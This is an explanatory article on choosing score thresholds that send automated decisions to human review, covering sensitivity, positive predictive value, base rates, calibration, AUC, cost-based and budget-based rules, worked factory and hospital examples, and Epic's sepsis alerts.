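# Setting thresholds for human review without statistical training

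## What a review threshold does

Many organisations use software that gives each case a numerical score. A hospital's system estimates the risk that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A law firm's system rates how likely a document is to matter in a lawsuit. People cannot look at every case, so somebody picks a threshold, the score at which a person steps in. Cases on one side of the threshold are flagged, through an alert on a nurse's screen, a warning to a user or an item in a review queue, for example. For the rest, the software decides the case itself or raises no alert.

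The people who pick thresholds are often hospital managers, police officers, lawyers or ordinary software users, and few of them have studied statistics. Their choice determines how many cases the staff must read and how many problems nobody will see. Understanding these effects takes only a few terms and some whole-number arithmetic.

### Low confidence and high risk

Some systems refer a case to a person when they have little confidence in their own answer. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), a paper on image analysis, traces this method to work that Chow published in 1970. *GLiDE* (2026), which presents a model for fast automated decisions, writes the rule as a formula. The operator sets a threshold *τ*, and for each case the system produces its best answer and a confidence *p* between 0 and 1. If *p* ≥ *τ*, the answer stands. Otherwise, the case goes to someone else. *Interpretable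 and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) pairs coverage, the share of cases in which the answer stands, with selective risk, the error rate among those cases. Raising *τ* usually lowers coverage, and the operator hopes that it also lowers selective risk. Some operators use tiers. The Alan Turing Institute's guide *Confidence Thresholding* gives the example of a system that acts alone above 95% confidence, triggers an extra check or a human review between 70% and 95%, and receives extensive oversight below 70%.

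Other systems raise an alert when an estimated risk is high. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide to its free service for detecting harmful text and images, describes one in current use. The service scores each item from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories and sets a flag in any category where it classifies the content as harmful. In the guide's example, a still from a war film scored 0.86 for violence, which was flagged, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which was not. Developers can use the results to fill a queue for human reviewers, and OpenAI advises them to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block.

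Both rules use the same mechanism. Suppose a system inspects parts and labels each one sound or faulty. If it labels a part sound with a confidence of 0.93, it estimates the risk of a fault at 0.07. "Review any part labelled sound with a confidence below 0.90" and "raise an alert when the risk of a fault exceeds 0.10" therefore pick out the same parts. An alert system sends every high-risk part to a person. A system that may also scrap parts on its own has a second threshold, say at a risk of 0.90, and people review only the parts between the two. The review load is the number of cases whose scores fall in that band, so the same pair of thresholds can produce few reviews in one month and many in another, depending on how the scores are spread. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) analyses this arrangement. Its calculation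 assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, but people who have just read a few hundred false alerts do.

Raising a confidence threshold sends more cases to people, while raising a risk threshold sends fewer, so an instruction to "raise the threshold" is ambiguous unless it names the scale. When a system chooses among many labels, reviewers are looking for the system's own mistakes. As the system becomes more accurate, it makes fewer mistakes and, other things being equal, reviewers find nothing wrong in a larger share of the cases they check.

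### A month of 10,000 cases

Suppose the inspection system scores 10,000 parts a month and 200 of them, or 2%, are faulty. The manager can choose between two risk thresholds. Threshold A, the lower one, catches 90% of the faulty parts and also flags 10% of the sound ones. Threshold B catches 60% of the faulty parts and flags 2% of the sound ones. The last column of the table shows the results of using threshold A in a second plant, where only 0.5% of the parts are faulty.

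| Term | How to work it out | Threshold A | Threshold B | Threshold A, second plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | faulty cases ÷ all cases | 2% (200) | 2% (200) | 0.5% (50) |
| Sensitivity | faulty cases flagged ÷ all faulty cases | 90% (180) | 60% (120) | 90% (45) |
| False-positive rate | sound cases flagged ÷ all sound cases | 10% (980) | 2% (196) | 10% (995) |
| Flagged cases | faulty and sound cases flagged | 1,160 | 316 | 1,040 |
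| Positive predictive value (PPV) | faulty cases flagged ÷ all flagged cases | 15.5% | 38% | 4.3% |
| Missed cases | faulty cases not flagged | 20 | 80 | 5 |
| Coverage | cases not flagged ÷ all cases | 88.4% | 96.8% | 89.6% |

Lawyers and computer scientists call sensitivity "recall", and computer scientists call PPV "precision". People easily confuse the two, because the same 180 parts appear in both. At threshold A, sensitivity is the share of faulty parts that are flagged (180 of 200), and PPV is the share of flagged parts that are faulty (180 of 1,160). Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that sensitivity depends on the true outcome, which nobody knows when the alert arrives, while PPV depends on the alert, which the reviewer already has. Fewer than one in six alerts at threshold A are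 right, though a manager who hears that the system catches 90% of faults may expect nine in ten to be.

With threshold A, the system handles 8,840 parts without human review, and 20 of them (about 0.2%) are faulty. With threshold B, it handles 9,684, of which 80 (0.8%) are faulty. Which threshold the plant can use depends partly on its review capacity, the number of flagged cases its reviewers can examine properly in a given time. A team that can review 400 parts a month could keep up with threshold B, but threshold A would use up its monthly capacity in about ten days.

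### The same threshold in another place

PPV follows from three of the numbers in the table. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, a study of tools that predict violence by people awaiting trial, gives the standard relation:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

A quicker way to calculate the PPV on paper starts with the likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. For threshold A it is 90 ÷ 10, so a faulty part is nine times as likely to raise a flag as a sound one. At a base rate of 2%, there are 49 sound parts for every faulty one. That gives 9 true flags for every 49 false ones, and a PPV of 9 ÷ 58, or 15.5%. In the second plant there are 199 sound parts for every faulty one, so the PPV falls to 9 ÷ 208, or 4.3%. For half of the flags to be right, the likelihood ratio must equal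 the number of sound parts per faulty part, which is 49 in the first plant and 199 in the second.

Both plants use the same system with the same threshold. Staff at the second plant check almost as many flagged parts as staff at the first (1,040 against 1,160) but find only 45 faults, compared with 180. A buyer who has seen the system perform well where faults are common has therefore learned little about what share of its alerts will be real faults where they are rare.

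When the base rate is high, most flags can be right even if the false-positive rate is also high. Van Calster and colleagues describe the results of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, for 894 women, of whom 434 (49%) had a malignant tumour. At a threshold of 10% risk, the model flagged 578 women, 414 correctly and 164 wrongly, and missed 20 malignant tumours. It flagged 36% of the women with benign tumours, a much higher false-positive rate than threshold A's, but 72% of its flags were right. If the base rate were 2% and both error rates stayed the same, about 5% of the flags would be right. Such projections are rough because the error rates may also change when a system moves to a new population.

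### Calibrated scores

A threshold of 10% risk makes sense only if a score of 0.10 means a 10% risk. If a system is calibrated, about 80% of the cases it scores 0.8 turn out to be faulty. To test calibration, a manager takes cases already known to be faulty or sound, groups them by score, and compares each group's average score with the share that were faulty. The table makes this comparison for the first plant, using scores invented to show a poorly calibrated system.

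| Group of parts | Number | Average score | Faults predicted by the scores | Faults found | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above threshold B | 316 | 0.80 | 253 | 120 | 38% |
| Between A and B | 844 | 0.40 | 338 | 60 | 7% |
| Below threshold A | 8,840 | 0.03 | 265 | 20 | 0.2% |

If the score were calibrated, the average score would match the observed fault rate in every row. Here, a part with a score of about 0.80 has a 38% chance of being faulty. The ranking is still useful because groups with higher scores contain a larger share of faults, but anyone who set the threshold by reading the scores as probabilities would greatly overestimate the share of alerts that are real faults.

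Raw scores of this kind are common. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) compared two image-recognition networks. The average confidence of an older network with five layers closely matched its accuracy, but the average confidence of a more accurate network with 110 layers was substantially higher than its accuracy. Scores can also be too low. In *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), a prototype for inspecting industrial surfaces, 237 of 270 samples scored below 0.90, although the system misclassified only two. ADNEX's probabilities were also too low overall, as doctors found 23% more malignant tumours among the 894 women than the probabilities added up to.

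A calibrated score may not stay calibrated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) explain in *Calibration* that a model developed where a disease is common may overestimate the risk where it is rarer, and that patients change over time as referral habits and treatments change. They also describe overfitting, in which a model too complex for its data learns random noise along with the pattern, so its high scores tend to be too high and its low scores too low. Calibration can also change when the supplier updates the model. OpenAI announced in *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model* that its scores were now designed to represent the probability of a violation, so that a threshold set for one model should work much the same with the next. In its current guide, however, it warns developers that policies built on the scores may need recalibration as the underlying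 model changes.

### What the AUC leaves out

Studies and sales material often sum up a system in one figure, the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the probability that the system scores a randomly chosen true problem above a randomly chosen sound case. A system that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every problem above every sound case has an AUC of 1.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If somebody divided every ADNEX probability by 100, its AUC would remain at 0.91, but no woman would reach the 10% threshold. The AUC also does not reflect the base rate. Pollanen estimates that, for a tool with an AUC of 0.70, about 70% of flags are right when half of all cases are true problems, about 25% when 10% are, and about 10% when 3% are. In the inspection example, a curve drawn with straight lines through thresholds A and B has an AUC of about 0.92, in a range that researchers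 commonly label good or excellent, but more than 95% of the flags at threshold A in the second plant are false.

Two models with nearly the same AUC can also produce very different workloads at the same threshold. The 2019 paper on calibration reports a comparison of two heart-disease risk models, QRISK2 (AUC 0.771) and NICE Framingham (AUC 0.776), on the records of two million British patients. At the usual threshold of 20% risk, QRISK2, which was well calibrated, would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while NICE Framingham, which overestimated the risk, would select 206. Somebody who chose the model with the higher AUC would therefore have selected nearly twice as many men for treatment.

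A perfectly calibrated score, one that states everyone's risk correctly, can still have a modest AUC. In *Risk prediction for individual patients*, van Dalen (2026) simulated 100,000 people who each had an event with exactly the probability their score stated. When most of the scores lay near the middle of the range, the AUC was only 0.67, because who falls ill among people with similar risks is a matter of chance. Such a score would work well for telling patients their risk but poorly for picking out the few who will need help. Van Calster, Collins and their co-authors conclude that no AUC value is high enough by itself to make a model "useful".

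The AUC alone is not enough to set a threshold, and the other information needed is often missing. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in heart surgery, reports that studies of machine-learning models omit calibration more often than any other performance measure. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) does not list the AUC, but gives a figure for each category that combines PPV and sensitivity over all possible thresholds. These figures range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. The document gives neither the threshold behind the flag nor the error rates at that threshold. A developer could not use it to fill in any column of the 10,000-case table, and would have to measure the rates on the application's own content.

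### Rates estimated from samples

To fill in the table of 10,000 cases, somebody would have to know which parts are faulty. In practice, people check a sample, and another sample of the same size would give a somewhat different estimate. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 such samples. Larger samples give narrower ranges.

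Missed cases are the hardest to estimate because nobody looks at them unless the organisation pays people to check unflagged cases. Suppose the first plant uses threshold A, and an inspector checks 500 of the 8,840 unflagged parts and finds one fault. The best estimate is that 0.2% of the unflagged parts are faulty, or about 18 missed faults a month. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 1.1%, or from a single missed fault to nearly a hundred, so 500 checks are too few to tell a good month from a poor one.

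Checking calibration takes even more data. The 2019 paper cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the condition and 200 without it to compare predicted and observed rates precisely. If 2% of a plant's parts are faulty, it would have to examine about 10,000 randomly chosen parts, a month's production, to find 200 faulty ones.

### Too many alerts and missed cases

Moving from threshold A to threshold B means reviewers check 844 fewer parts a month. Of those parts, 784 are sound and 60 are faulty, so the plant avoids about 13 reviews of sound parts for each additional fault it lets through. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of a review and of a missed fault. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same choice in hospitals. Using the same model, a ward that prioritizes early detection can set a low threshold and accept more false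 alerts, while a short-staffed ward can set a high threshold and focus on the patients at greatest risk.

If a review threshold lets through too many alerts, reviewers run out of time or stop paying attention and miss real problems, but if it lets through too few, the problems never reach them. The Alan Turing Institute lists both dangers among the method's limitations, and adds that a system may be highly confident and wrong, particularly with inputs unlike those it was built on. No workable confidence threshold will catch those cases.

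A weak score both misses cases and flags the wrong ones. Pollanen used the records of 4,743 people in Broward County, Florida, to calculate the performance of COMPAS, an American tool that rates the risk posed by defendants. The base rate of violent reoffending was 17.3%. The "high risk" flag caught 39.6% of the people who reoffended (95% confidence interval 34.2% to 45.1%), so it missed about six in ten. The flag was right 47% of the time (41% to 53%), so it may or may not have been right more often than wrong. The data cover one county and measure reoffending by arrests, which depend on where the police look as well as on what people do.

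Moving the threshold would reduce one of these failures but increase the other. Pollanen proves that recalibration would not help either, because the usual methods change people's scores but not their order, so a threshold can separate them no better than before. Only a score that carries more information about who will reoffend could reduce both failures together. How often a flag is right also depends on the base rate. Pollanen gives typical base rates of 2% to 5% for violent re-arrest before trial. At those rates, a flag of the same quality would be right between 8% and 18% of the time and would still miss six in ten of the people who go on to be re-arrested for violence.

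## Rules for choosing a threshold

Many people choose a threshold by keeping a default or typing in a round number, without noticing that they are making a decision. Others compare the cost of a review with the cost of an error, work out how many alerts the staff can handle, or set the share of problems that the system must catch. These methods require different information, so the choice between them depends partly on what the person in charge can find out.

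### Round numbers and defaults

Using a round number as the threshold requires no data or arithmetic. The most common default is 0.50, which Muric and Minton point out produces the most correct decisions if the scores are calibrated. But counting correct decisions gives equal weight to missed cases and false alerts. In the first plant, software that passed every part unchecked would be right 98% of the time.

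The steel-inspection prototype in *RobustDefect-LLM* sorts photographs of surfaces into six kinds of defect and sends an image to a person when its confidence is below 0.90. Its developers chose this threshold while building the prototype because they preferred caution to automation, and did not systematically compare it with others. As a result, 237 of the 270 test images went to people. The system had classified 223 of these correctly with a confidence between 0.60 and 0.90. Both of its errors were among the other 14, which scored below 0.60. Reviewers would have confirmed 235 correct answers to find the two errors.

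A threshold of 0.90 would be reasonable if a confidence of 0.80 meant one error in five, but the 223 images had an average confidence of 0.80 and no errors. With a threshold of 0.60, people would have checked 14 images and still caught both errors. Nobody could have known that before the test, though, and two errors are too few to choose a threshold from. The test images were also clean. When the developers added mild blur, noise and changes in brightness, accuracy fell from 99% to 88%, and with stronger changes it fell below 40%.

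*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes a bedside monitor for cardiac intensive care. Every five minutes, its software estimates the risk that within 12 hours a patient will die or need a ventilator or certain drugs that support the circulation. The settings included an alert threshold of 0.72, described as the best balance between positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct) and sensitivity (the share of real cases that trigger an alert), but nobody had derived it from data. When Boulanger tested it on past records from a Boston hospital, only 621 of 160,748 five-minute periods reached 0.72, and the alerts caught 12.9% of the stays in which a patient deteriorated.

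The score performed well, with an AUC of 0.816 and predicted risks that differed from the observed rates by an average of about 0.1 percentage points. But a deterioration followed only 4.4% of the periods, and very few patients ever had a 72% risk of one. A threshold of 0.72 was therefore extreme for these patients, even though it looks moderate on a scale from 0 to 1. A hospital that copied it would have a system that rarely raised an alert despite its good test results. Boulanger considers this the kind of failure people are least likely to notice.

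Boulanger then derived new thresholds from the data. One maximises F1, a combination of PPV and sensitivity that is high only when both are high. The others each reach a chosen sensitivity.

| Basis for the threshold | Threshold | Sensitivity (five-minute periods) | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 0.72 | 4.3% | not reported |
| Highest F1 | 0.153 | 35.2% | 27.9% |
| 80% sensitivity | 0.037 | 80% | 10.3% |
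| 90% sensitivity | 0.023 | 90% | 8.0% |
| 95% sensitivity | 0.012 | 95% | 6.8% |

A threshold set for 90% sensitivity caught 99.0% of the deteriorating stays instead of 12.9%. It also raised the number of alerts from 0.06 to 2.11 per patient per day, even though the software combined repeated alerts about the same episode. In a unit with 20 patients, that is an increase from about one alert a day to 42. The 99.0% is less impressive because the new threshold produced an average of 2.7 alerts per stay, while fewer than a quarter of stays included a deterioration, so many patients must have set off alerts without deteriorating. The table shows the results to expect from each threshold, but a hospital still needs a reason to prefer one.

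### Comparing the cost of a review with the cost of an error

Suppose the software is about to settle a case by itself, and *p* is the probability that it is wrong. An error that gets through causes a loss *L*. A review costs *c*, and reviewers catch a share *d* of the errors they see.

Without a review, the expected loss is *pL*. With a review, the organisation pays *c*, and the errors that reviewers overlook still cost (1 − *d*)*pL* on average. The review is worthwhile when

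*c* + (1 − *d*)*pL* < *pL*

Subtracting (1 − *d*)*pL* from both sides leaves *c* < *dpL*, and dividing by *dL* gives the rule:

*p* > *c* ÷ (*dL*)

A case deserves a review when the expected loss the review prevents is greater than its cost. Suppose that in the inspection plant a review costs 5, a fault that reaches a customer costs 200, and reviewers catch 90% of the faults in the parts they check. Reviewing a faulty part then prevents an average loss of 180, so people should check any part whose risk of being faulty is above 5 ÷ 180, which is about 2.8%, or one in 36.

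The rule omits the base rate because a calibrated score already accounts for it. If both plants have calibrated scores and the same costs, both should use a threshold of 2.8%, although the number of flagged parts will differ.

The next table applies these costs to the month of 10,000 parts. The faults that get through include those reviewers overlook (18 with threshold A and 12 with threshold B).

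| Policy | Reviews | Cost of reviews | Faults that get through | Loss from faults | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 200 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Threshold B | 316 | 1,580 | 92 | 18,400 | 19,980 |
| Threshold A | 1,160 | 5,800 | 38 | 7,600 | 13,400 |
| Review of every part | 10,000 | 50,000 | 20 | 4,000 | 54,000 |

Reviewing everything costs more than any other policy, including reviewing nothing. Threshold A costs the least. It flags 844 more parts than threshold B, and 7.1% of these are faulty, well above the break-even rate of 2.8%. Checking them costs 4,220 and prevents losses of 10,800, so the plant gains 6,580 a month. A manager whose team can check only 400 parts a month could use this figure to argue for more inspectors. But if the heavier workload made inspectors less careful, and the share of faults they catch fell from 90% to less than about 72%, threshold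 B would be cheaper.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a variant for software that reads invoices and bank statements. The paper is theoretical and reports no tests. It assumes that after a review, an item such as a payment amount has a fixed probability *r* of being wrong, however doubtful it was before. The expected loss with a review is then *c* + *rL*, and a review is worthwhile when

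*p* > *r* + *c* ÷ *L*

With the plant's costs and an *r* of 0.5%, the threshold is 3.0%, close to the earlier result. The two versions differ more in their assumptions about easy and difficult cases. With a fixed *r*, review can add errors. If an amount has a 0.2% chance of being wrong and reviewed amounts are wrong 0.5% of the time, perhaps because reviewers sometimes mistype correct figures, the amount should be accepted without review. Reviewers never add errors under a fixed *d*, but they miss more of them in cases where the software is more likely to be wrong. Neither assumption will be exactly right, and a manager can test both by adding cases with known answers to the review queue.

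A manager who confuses the two will set the threshold far too high. If reviewers miss 10% of errors and the manager enters 10% as *r*, the threshold comes out at 12.5% instead of 2.8%.

Lonkar also concludes that one threshold will rarely suit every item in a document. A misread payment amount can cause a much larger loss than a misread letter in a description, so the amount warrants review even when the risk of a misreading is lower.

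The cost rule uses the score as a probability, so it fails when the scores are poorly calibrated. In the first plant's invented scores, the 8,840 parts below threshold A had an average score of 0.03, but only 0.2% of them were faulty. A manager who set the threshold at 0.028 could send thousands of these parts to the inspectors. The inspectors would check about 440 parts for each faulty one, spending 2,200 to prevent an average loss of 180.

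The other weakness is that people may be unable to say how bad each kind of error is. Boulanger's version of the rule divides the harm from a false alert by the combined harm from a false alert and a missed deterioration. If a missed deterioration is five times as bad as a false alert, the threshold is 1 ÷ 6, or about 0.17. But Boulanger offers the ratio of five only as an illustration and knows of no study that has measured it for cardiac intensive care. The harm from a missed deterioration probably also varies from patient to patient. And once software combines repeated alerts, the harm from false alerts falls on staff once per episode instead of once per five-minute period, which would require a new calculation.

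### When people disagree about the costs

In 2006, Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis, a way to compare prediction models without first agreeing on how bad each kind of error is. It starts with the lowest risk at which someone would act. Most people find it easier to state this as a number of cases. If a manager would check up to 36 parts to find one faulty part, the threshold for review is a risk of 1 in 36, or 2.8%.

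Vickers and Elkin call this risk the threshold probability, *t*, and use it to calculate the net benefit of a model:

net benefit = (true flags − false flags × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)) ÷ all cases

The fraction *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) converts false flags into the same unit as true ones. For the manager who would check 36 parts, it is 1 ÷ 35, so 35 false flags cancel out one true flag. Threshold A produces 180 true flags and 980 false ones. The false flags cancel out 28 of the true ones and leave 152. In other words, threshold A is worth as much to this manager as a system that finds 152 faults a month without any false flags. (Dividing by the 10,000 parts gives the net benefit in its usual form, 0.0152.)

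The table repeats the calculation for managers with different views. Reviewing nothing always scores zero.

| Most parts the manager would check to find one fault | Threshold probability | Threshold A | Threshold B | Review of every part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 170 | 118 | 101 |
| 36 | 2.8% | 152 | 114 | −80 |
| 10 | 10% | 71 | 98 | −889 |
| 5 | 20% | −65 | 71 | −2,250 |

Threshold A is better than threshold B for anyone who would check more than about 14 parts to find one fault. A production manager who would check 20 and a safety officer who would check 200 can therefore both choose A, even if they never agree on how many checks finding a fault is worth. If the production manager would check only 10, B is better for the manager, and the table shows how much each of them would lose by accepting the other's choice.

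A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of threshold probabilities and compares it with acting on every case and acting on none. The score threshold changes to match each threshold probability, so each point shows how useful the model would be to somebody who would act on cases at or above that probability. The calculation needs cases with known outcomes. It also doesn't account for review capacity, so threshold A is worth 152 faults only if somebody checks all 1,160 flagged parts.

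The same arithmetic shows how bad one error must be relative to the other for a given threshold to make sense. If the score is calibrated, the bedside monitor's original threshold of 0.72 makes sense only if a false alert is more than two and a half times as bad as a missed deterioration. A doctor who could not put a number on how bad either error is would probably still reject that ratio. The threshold for 90% sensitivity, 0.023, implies that a missed deterioration is about 42 times as bad as a false alert.

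The threshold with the highest F1, 0.153, implies a ratio of about 5.5, which nobody chose. Muric and Minton cite a result that, with calibrated scores, the threshold that maximises F1 is always half of the F1 it achieves. The threshold therefore depends on the base rate and on how well the model separates the cases, and so does the weight it gives to a missed patient.

### An alert budget

With an alert budget, designers first fix the number of alerts and then derive the threshold from it. A head nurse may know how many alerts the staff can answer without being able to quantify the harm of a missed deterioration. Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026), in *From Sentiment to Signal*, propose an alert budget for an intensive-care tool that would alert staff when the risk suggested by doctors' and nurses' notes differs enough from the risk suggested by monitors and laboratory results.

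Suppose software in a 20-bed intensive-care unit scores every patient every four hours, which makes 120 scores a day. Checking on a patient after an alert takes ten minutes, and the staff can spare an hour a day for it, so they can handle six alerts a day, or 5% of the scores. To find the threshold, someone sorts the 3,600 scores from the past 30 days and picks the value that 180 of them exceeded. This can be done in a spreadsheet, without knowing which patients deteriorated or whether the scores are calibrated.

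If patients deteriorate after three of the 120 scorings, a threshold with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% would produce 2.4 true alerts and 11.7 false ones, or about 14 a day, more than twice the budget. To keep to six alerts and still catch 60% of the deteriorations, the system would need a false-positive rate of 3.6%. Only some scores separate patients well enough to do this, so a unit should test its own system before accepting the budget.

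Units can also reduce alerts without raising the threshold. In Boulanger's test, alerting on every five-minute period above the threshold would have produced 21.2 alerts per patient per day at about 90% sensitivity. Combining alerts from the same episode removed 90% of them. Anyone who reports a number of alerts should therefore say whether it counts periods or episodes. Martin-Loeches and Cai would also withhold an alert when the software's estimate is too uncertain. Their tool would display and count these occasions so that staff do not take the lack of an alert as reassurance.

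A budget controls only the number of alerts, so many cases can be missed without anyone noticing. In *Implementation of an opioid use disorder (OUD) machine-learning phenotype in real-time*, Li, Iscoe and colleagues (2026) tested software that alerts staff in three American emergency departments to patients who may be addicted to opioids. The alerts help staff recruit patients for a clinical trial and start treatment. The researchers wanted a threshold that would limit alerts, and in 2025 the software flagged 28,284 of 866,569 visits, about 77 a day.

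Doctors then examined the records of 217 patients. Of the 103 the software had flagged, 92 had the disorder, a PPV of 89.3%. Of the 114 it had not flagged, five had the disorder. But unflagged visits made up almost 97% of the total. If the disorder was as common across all unflagged visits as in this sample, the software missed roughly 37,000 visits in the year and correctly flagged about 25,000. Li and colleagues estimate its sensitivity at 40%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 24% to 64%, because the estimate of missed cases rests on five patients. Staff who saw only the alerts would have found nearly nine in ten of them correct and would not have known about the missed cases.

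A lower threshold might have found many more patients with a modest drop in PPV. In a test on older records, which used diagnosis codes in place of a doctor's judgment, lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.25 raised sensitivity from 55% to 89% and reduced PPV from 94.5% to 84.5%. The number of flagged patients would have nearly doubled. A short, accurate list may be better for recruiting patients to a trial, but a hospital that wanted to offer treatment to everyone who needs it would have good reason to review the extra alerts.

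A fixed number of alerts can also be too few on days when many patients deteriorate. If deteriorations in the 20-bed unit rose from three to nine, six alerts could not cover them all, however good the score. If the unit kept the threshold fixed instead, more patients would cross it and the staff would exceed their hour. Somebody has to decide in advance whether the threshold or the number of alerts may change on such days.

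### A target for sensitivity or errors

Sometimes the people in charge already have a target, such as catching 90% of deteriorations in a hospital. To find the threshold, they collect past cases with known outcomes, sort the true problems by score, and take the score that 90% of them reached. With 200 known problems, this is the score of the one ranked 180th from the top. The method works with uncalibrated scores, because only their order matters, and nobody has to state any costs.

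A sensitivity target does not limit the number of alerts, so staff must accept however many result. In the table for the bedside monitor, raising the sensitivity from 80% to 95% increases the number of flagged periods by about 80%. But a target allows a fair comparison between systems. Boulanger set the monitor and NEWS, a widely used vital-signs score, to the same sensitivity of 80%. For each patient, NEWS would flag about 71 of the 96 five-minute periods in an eight-hour shift, and the monitor would flag about 33. Comparing the systems at their usual thresholds would have mixed differences in quality with differences in how readily each threshold triggers an alert.

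A sensitivity target also counts an alert as a success when staff already suspect the problem. To see how far this might affect the monitor, Boulanger built a version that used only 29 measures of how staff had treated and documented each patient, such as whether they had ordered a certain blood test. Without vital signs or test results, this version still reached an AUC of 0.767, compared with 0.815 for the full version. Doctors order more tests when they are worried, so some of the alerts may follow their concern instead of preceding it. But the measures also reflect how ill a patient is, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

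Other targets limit the share of errors among the cases that the software settles alone. A small test can be misleading here. The steel-inspection prototype made no errors in the 33 images it would have handled without a person, but *RobustDefect-LLM* gives a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy that reaches down to 89.4%, so the result is consistent with an error rate of 10%.

Lonkar gives a formula for such cases. If a test of *n* independent cases finds no errors, the highest error rate consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is

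1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives almost the same answer and needs no calculator. A test of 300 cases without an error supports a claim that the error rate is below 1%. A claim of "below 0.1%" requires about 3,000 cases without an error, and more if the cases resemble one another, as pages from the same bank statement do.

Lonkar adds that people should choose the threshold using one set of cases and then test it once on another. If they adjust it after seeing the test errors, the result no longer shows how the threshold will perform on new cases. The threshold of 0.60 for the steel images, which looks perfect in hindsight, would therefore need a fresh test. If no threshold meets the target, the software should not work unsupervised.

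A threshold may also meet its target on old data but miss it on new cases, even within a single hospital. Boulanger trained a monitor on one hospital's admissions from 2008 to 2019 and tested it on those from 2020 to 2022. Between the two periods, the share of monitored periods followed by a deterioration rose from 4.4% to 6.0%. The monitor ranked patients as well as before, but the average gap between predicted and observed risk grew to 1.9 percentage points. The threshold for 90% sensitivity is only 2.3%, so an error of that size could move many patients across it. Refitting the last stage of the model on recent outcomes closed the gap. Methods that attach a statistical guarantee to the threshold also rely on new cases resembling the old ones.

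### Two thresholds with review between them

Software that may both accept and reject cases on its own needs two thresholds. Muric and Minton choose both together. The user sets a review budget and a measure of success, such as the number of correct decisions or F1. A computer tries many pairs of thresholds and picks the pair that scores best on that measure without exceeding the budget.

If the aim is to get as many decisions right as possible, reviewers should start with the cases whose risk is closest to 50% and work outwards until the budget runs out. A case with a 50% risk has an even chance of being decided wrongly, while a case with a risk of 5% or 95% has a one in 20 chance.

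Different costs move this band. Suppose the inspection plant's software can also scrap parts, and that scrapping a sound part wastes 40 while scrapping a faulty one costs nothing. The lower threshold stays at 2.8%, where a review becomes cheaper than letting the part through. At the upper threshold, scrapping becomes cheaper than a review:

40 × (1 − *p*) < 5 + 0.1 × 200 × *p*

This holds when *p* is above 58%. The plant should pass parts with a risk below 2.8%, scrap those above 58%, and have people check everything in between.

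Muric and Minton's calculation assumes perfect reviewers, but the plant's inspectors overlook one fault in ten. Assuming they were perfect would only lower the plant's lower threshold from 2.8% to 2.5%, but it would raise the upper one from 58% to 87.5%. Sending a part that is probably faulty to inspectors who miss some faults carries a real risk, so scrapping it becomes the safer choice at a much lower probability of a fault.

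Muric and Minton simulated 10,000 cases at a time with 900 pairs of thresholds to show how F1 changes with the share of cases people review. In a simulation where most scores were close to 0 or 1, reviewing 20% of the cases gave an F1 of about 0.93 at best, and each further review added less than the one before. The same calculation on a real system that decides whether two records describe the same person or thing gave an F1 above 0.985 with people reviewing fewer than 3% of the record pairs.

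Muric and Minton did not know which of the real pairs were true matches, so they estimated the number of errors in that second result by assuming that the scores were calibrated. If the scores were overconfident, the real F1 would be lower, and the extra errors would be among the pairs that no person looked at. The plant would have the same problem because its scores are poorly calibrated. The 316 parts above threshold B have an average score of 0.80, so with an upper threshold of 0.58 the software would scrap many of them without human review, although 62% of the group are sound. Before letting software reject cases on its own, an organisation should have people check a random sample of the cases the software would reject.

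## Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to a large share of American hospitals. The software includes the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold set by the hospital. Epic released the first version in 2018 and a second in 2022, and hundreds of hospitals have used one or the other. Several research teams have since compared the scores with what happened to the patients and found that the same threshold can work quite differently in different places.

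### The score and the alert

The model calculates a new score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in a patient's record. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the researcher Karandeep Singh explains that a score from version 1 reflects the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. Michigan's hospital alerted staff at a score of 6, and many other hospitals used 5 or 6.

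If the score is read as a percentage chance of sepsis, a threshold of 6 means that a hospital would check up to about 17 patients to find one who is about to develop it. Most alerts would probably be false even if the score were perfectly calibrated. A hospital could reasonably accept this because sepsis can be fatal.

The work that follows an alert depends on the hospital. Aquino's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* (CAP Today, 2019) describes how Saint Louis University Hospital set the threshold at 6 in the emergency department and 8 on the wards. When a patient reached it, a warning popped up on the clinician's screen. If the symptoms fitted sepsis, the clinician had to open a list of standard sepsis orders. Otherwise, they could record that the symptoms did not fit, that the patient needed further assessment or that treatment had already begun. Staff responded to roughly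 50% to 60% of the alerts within 30 minutes.

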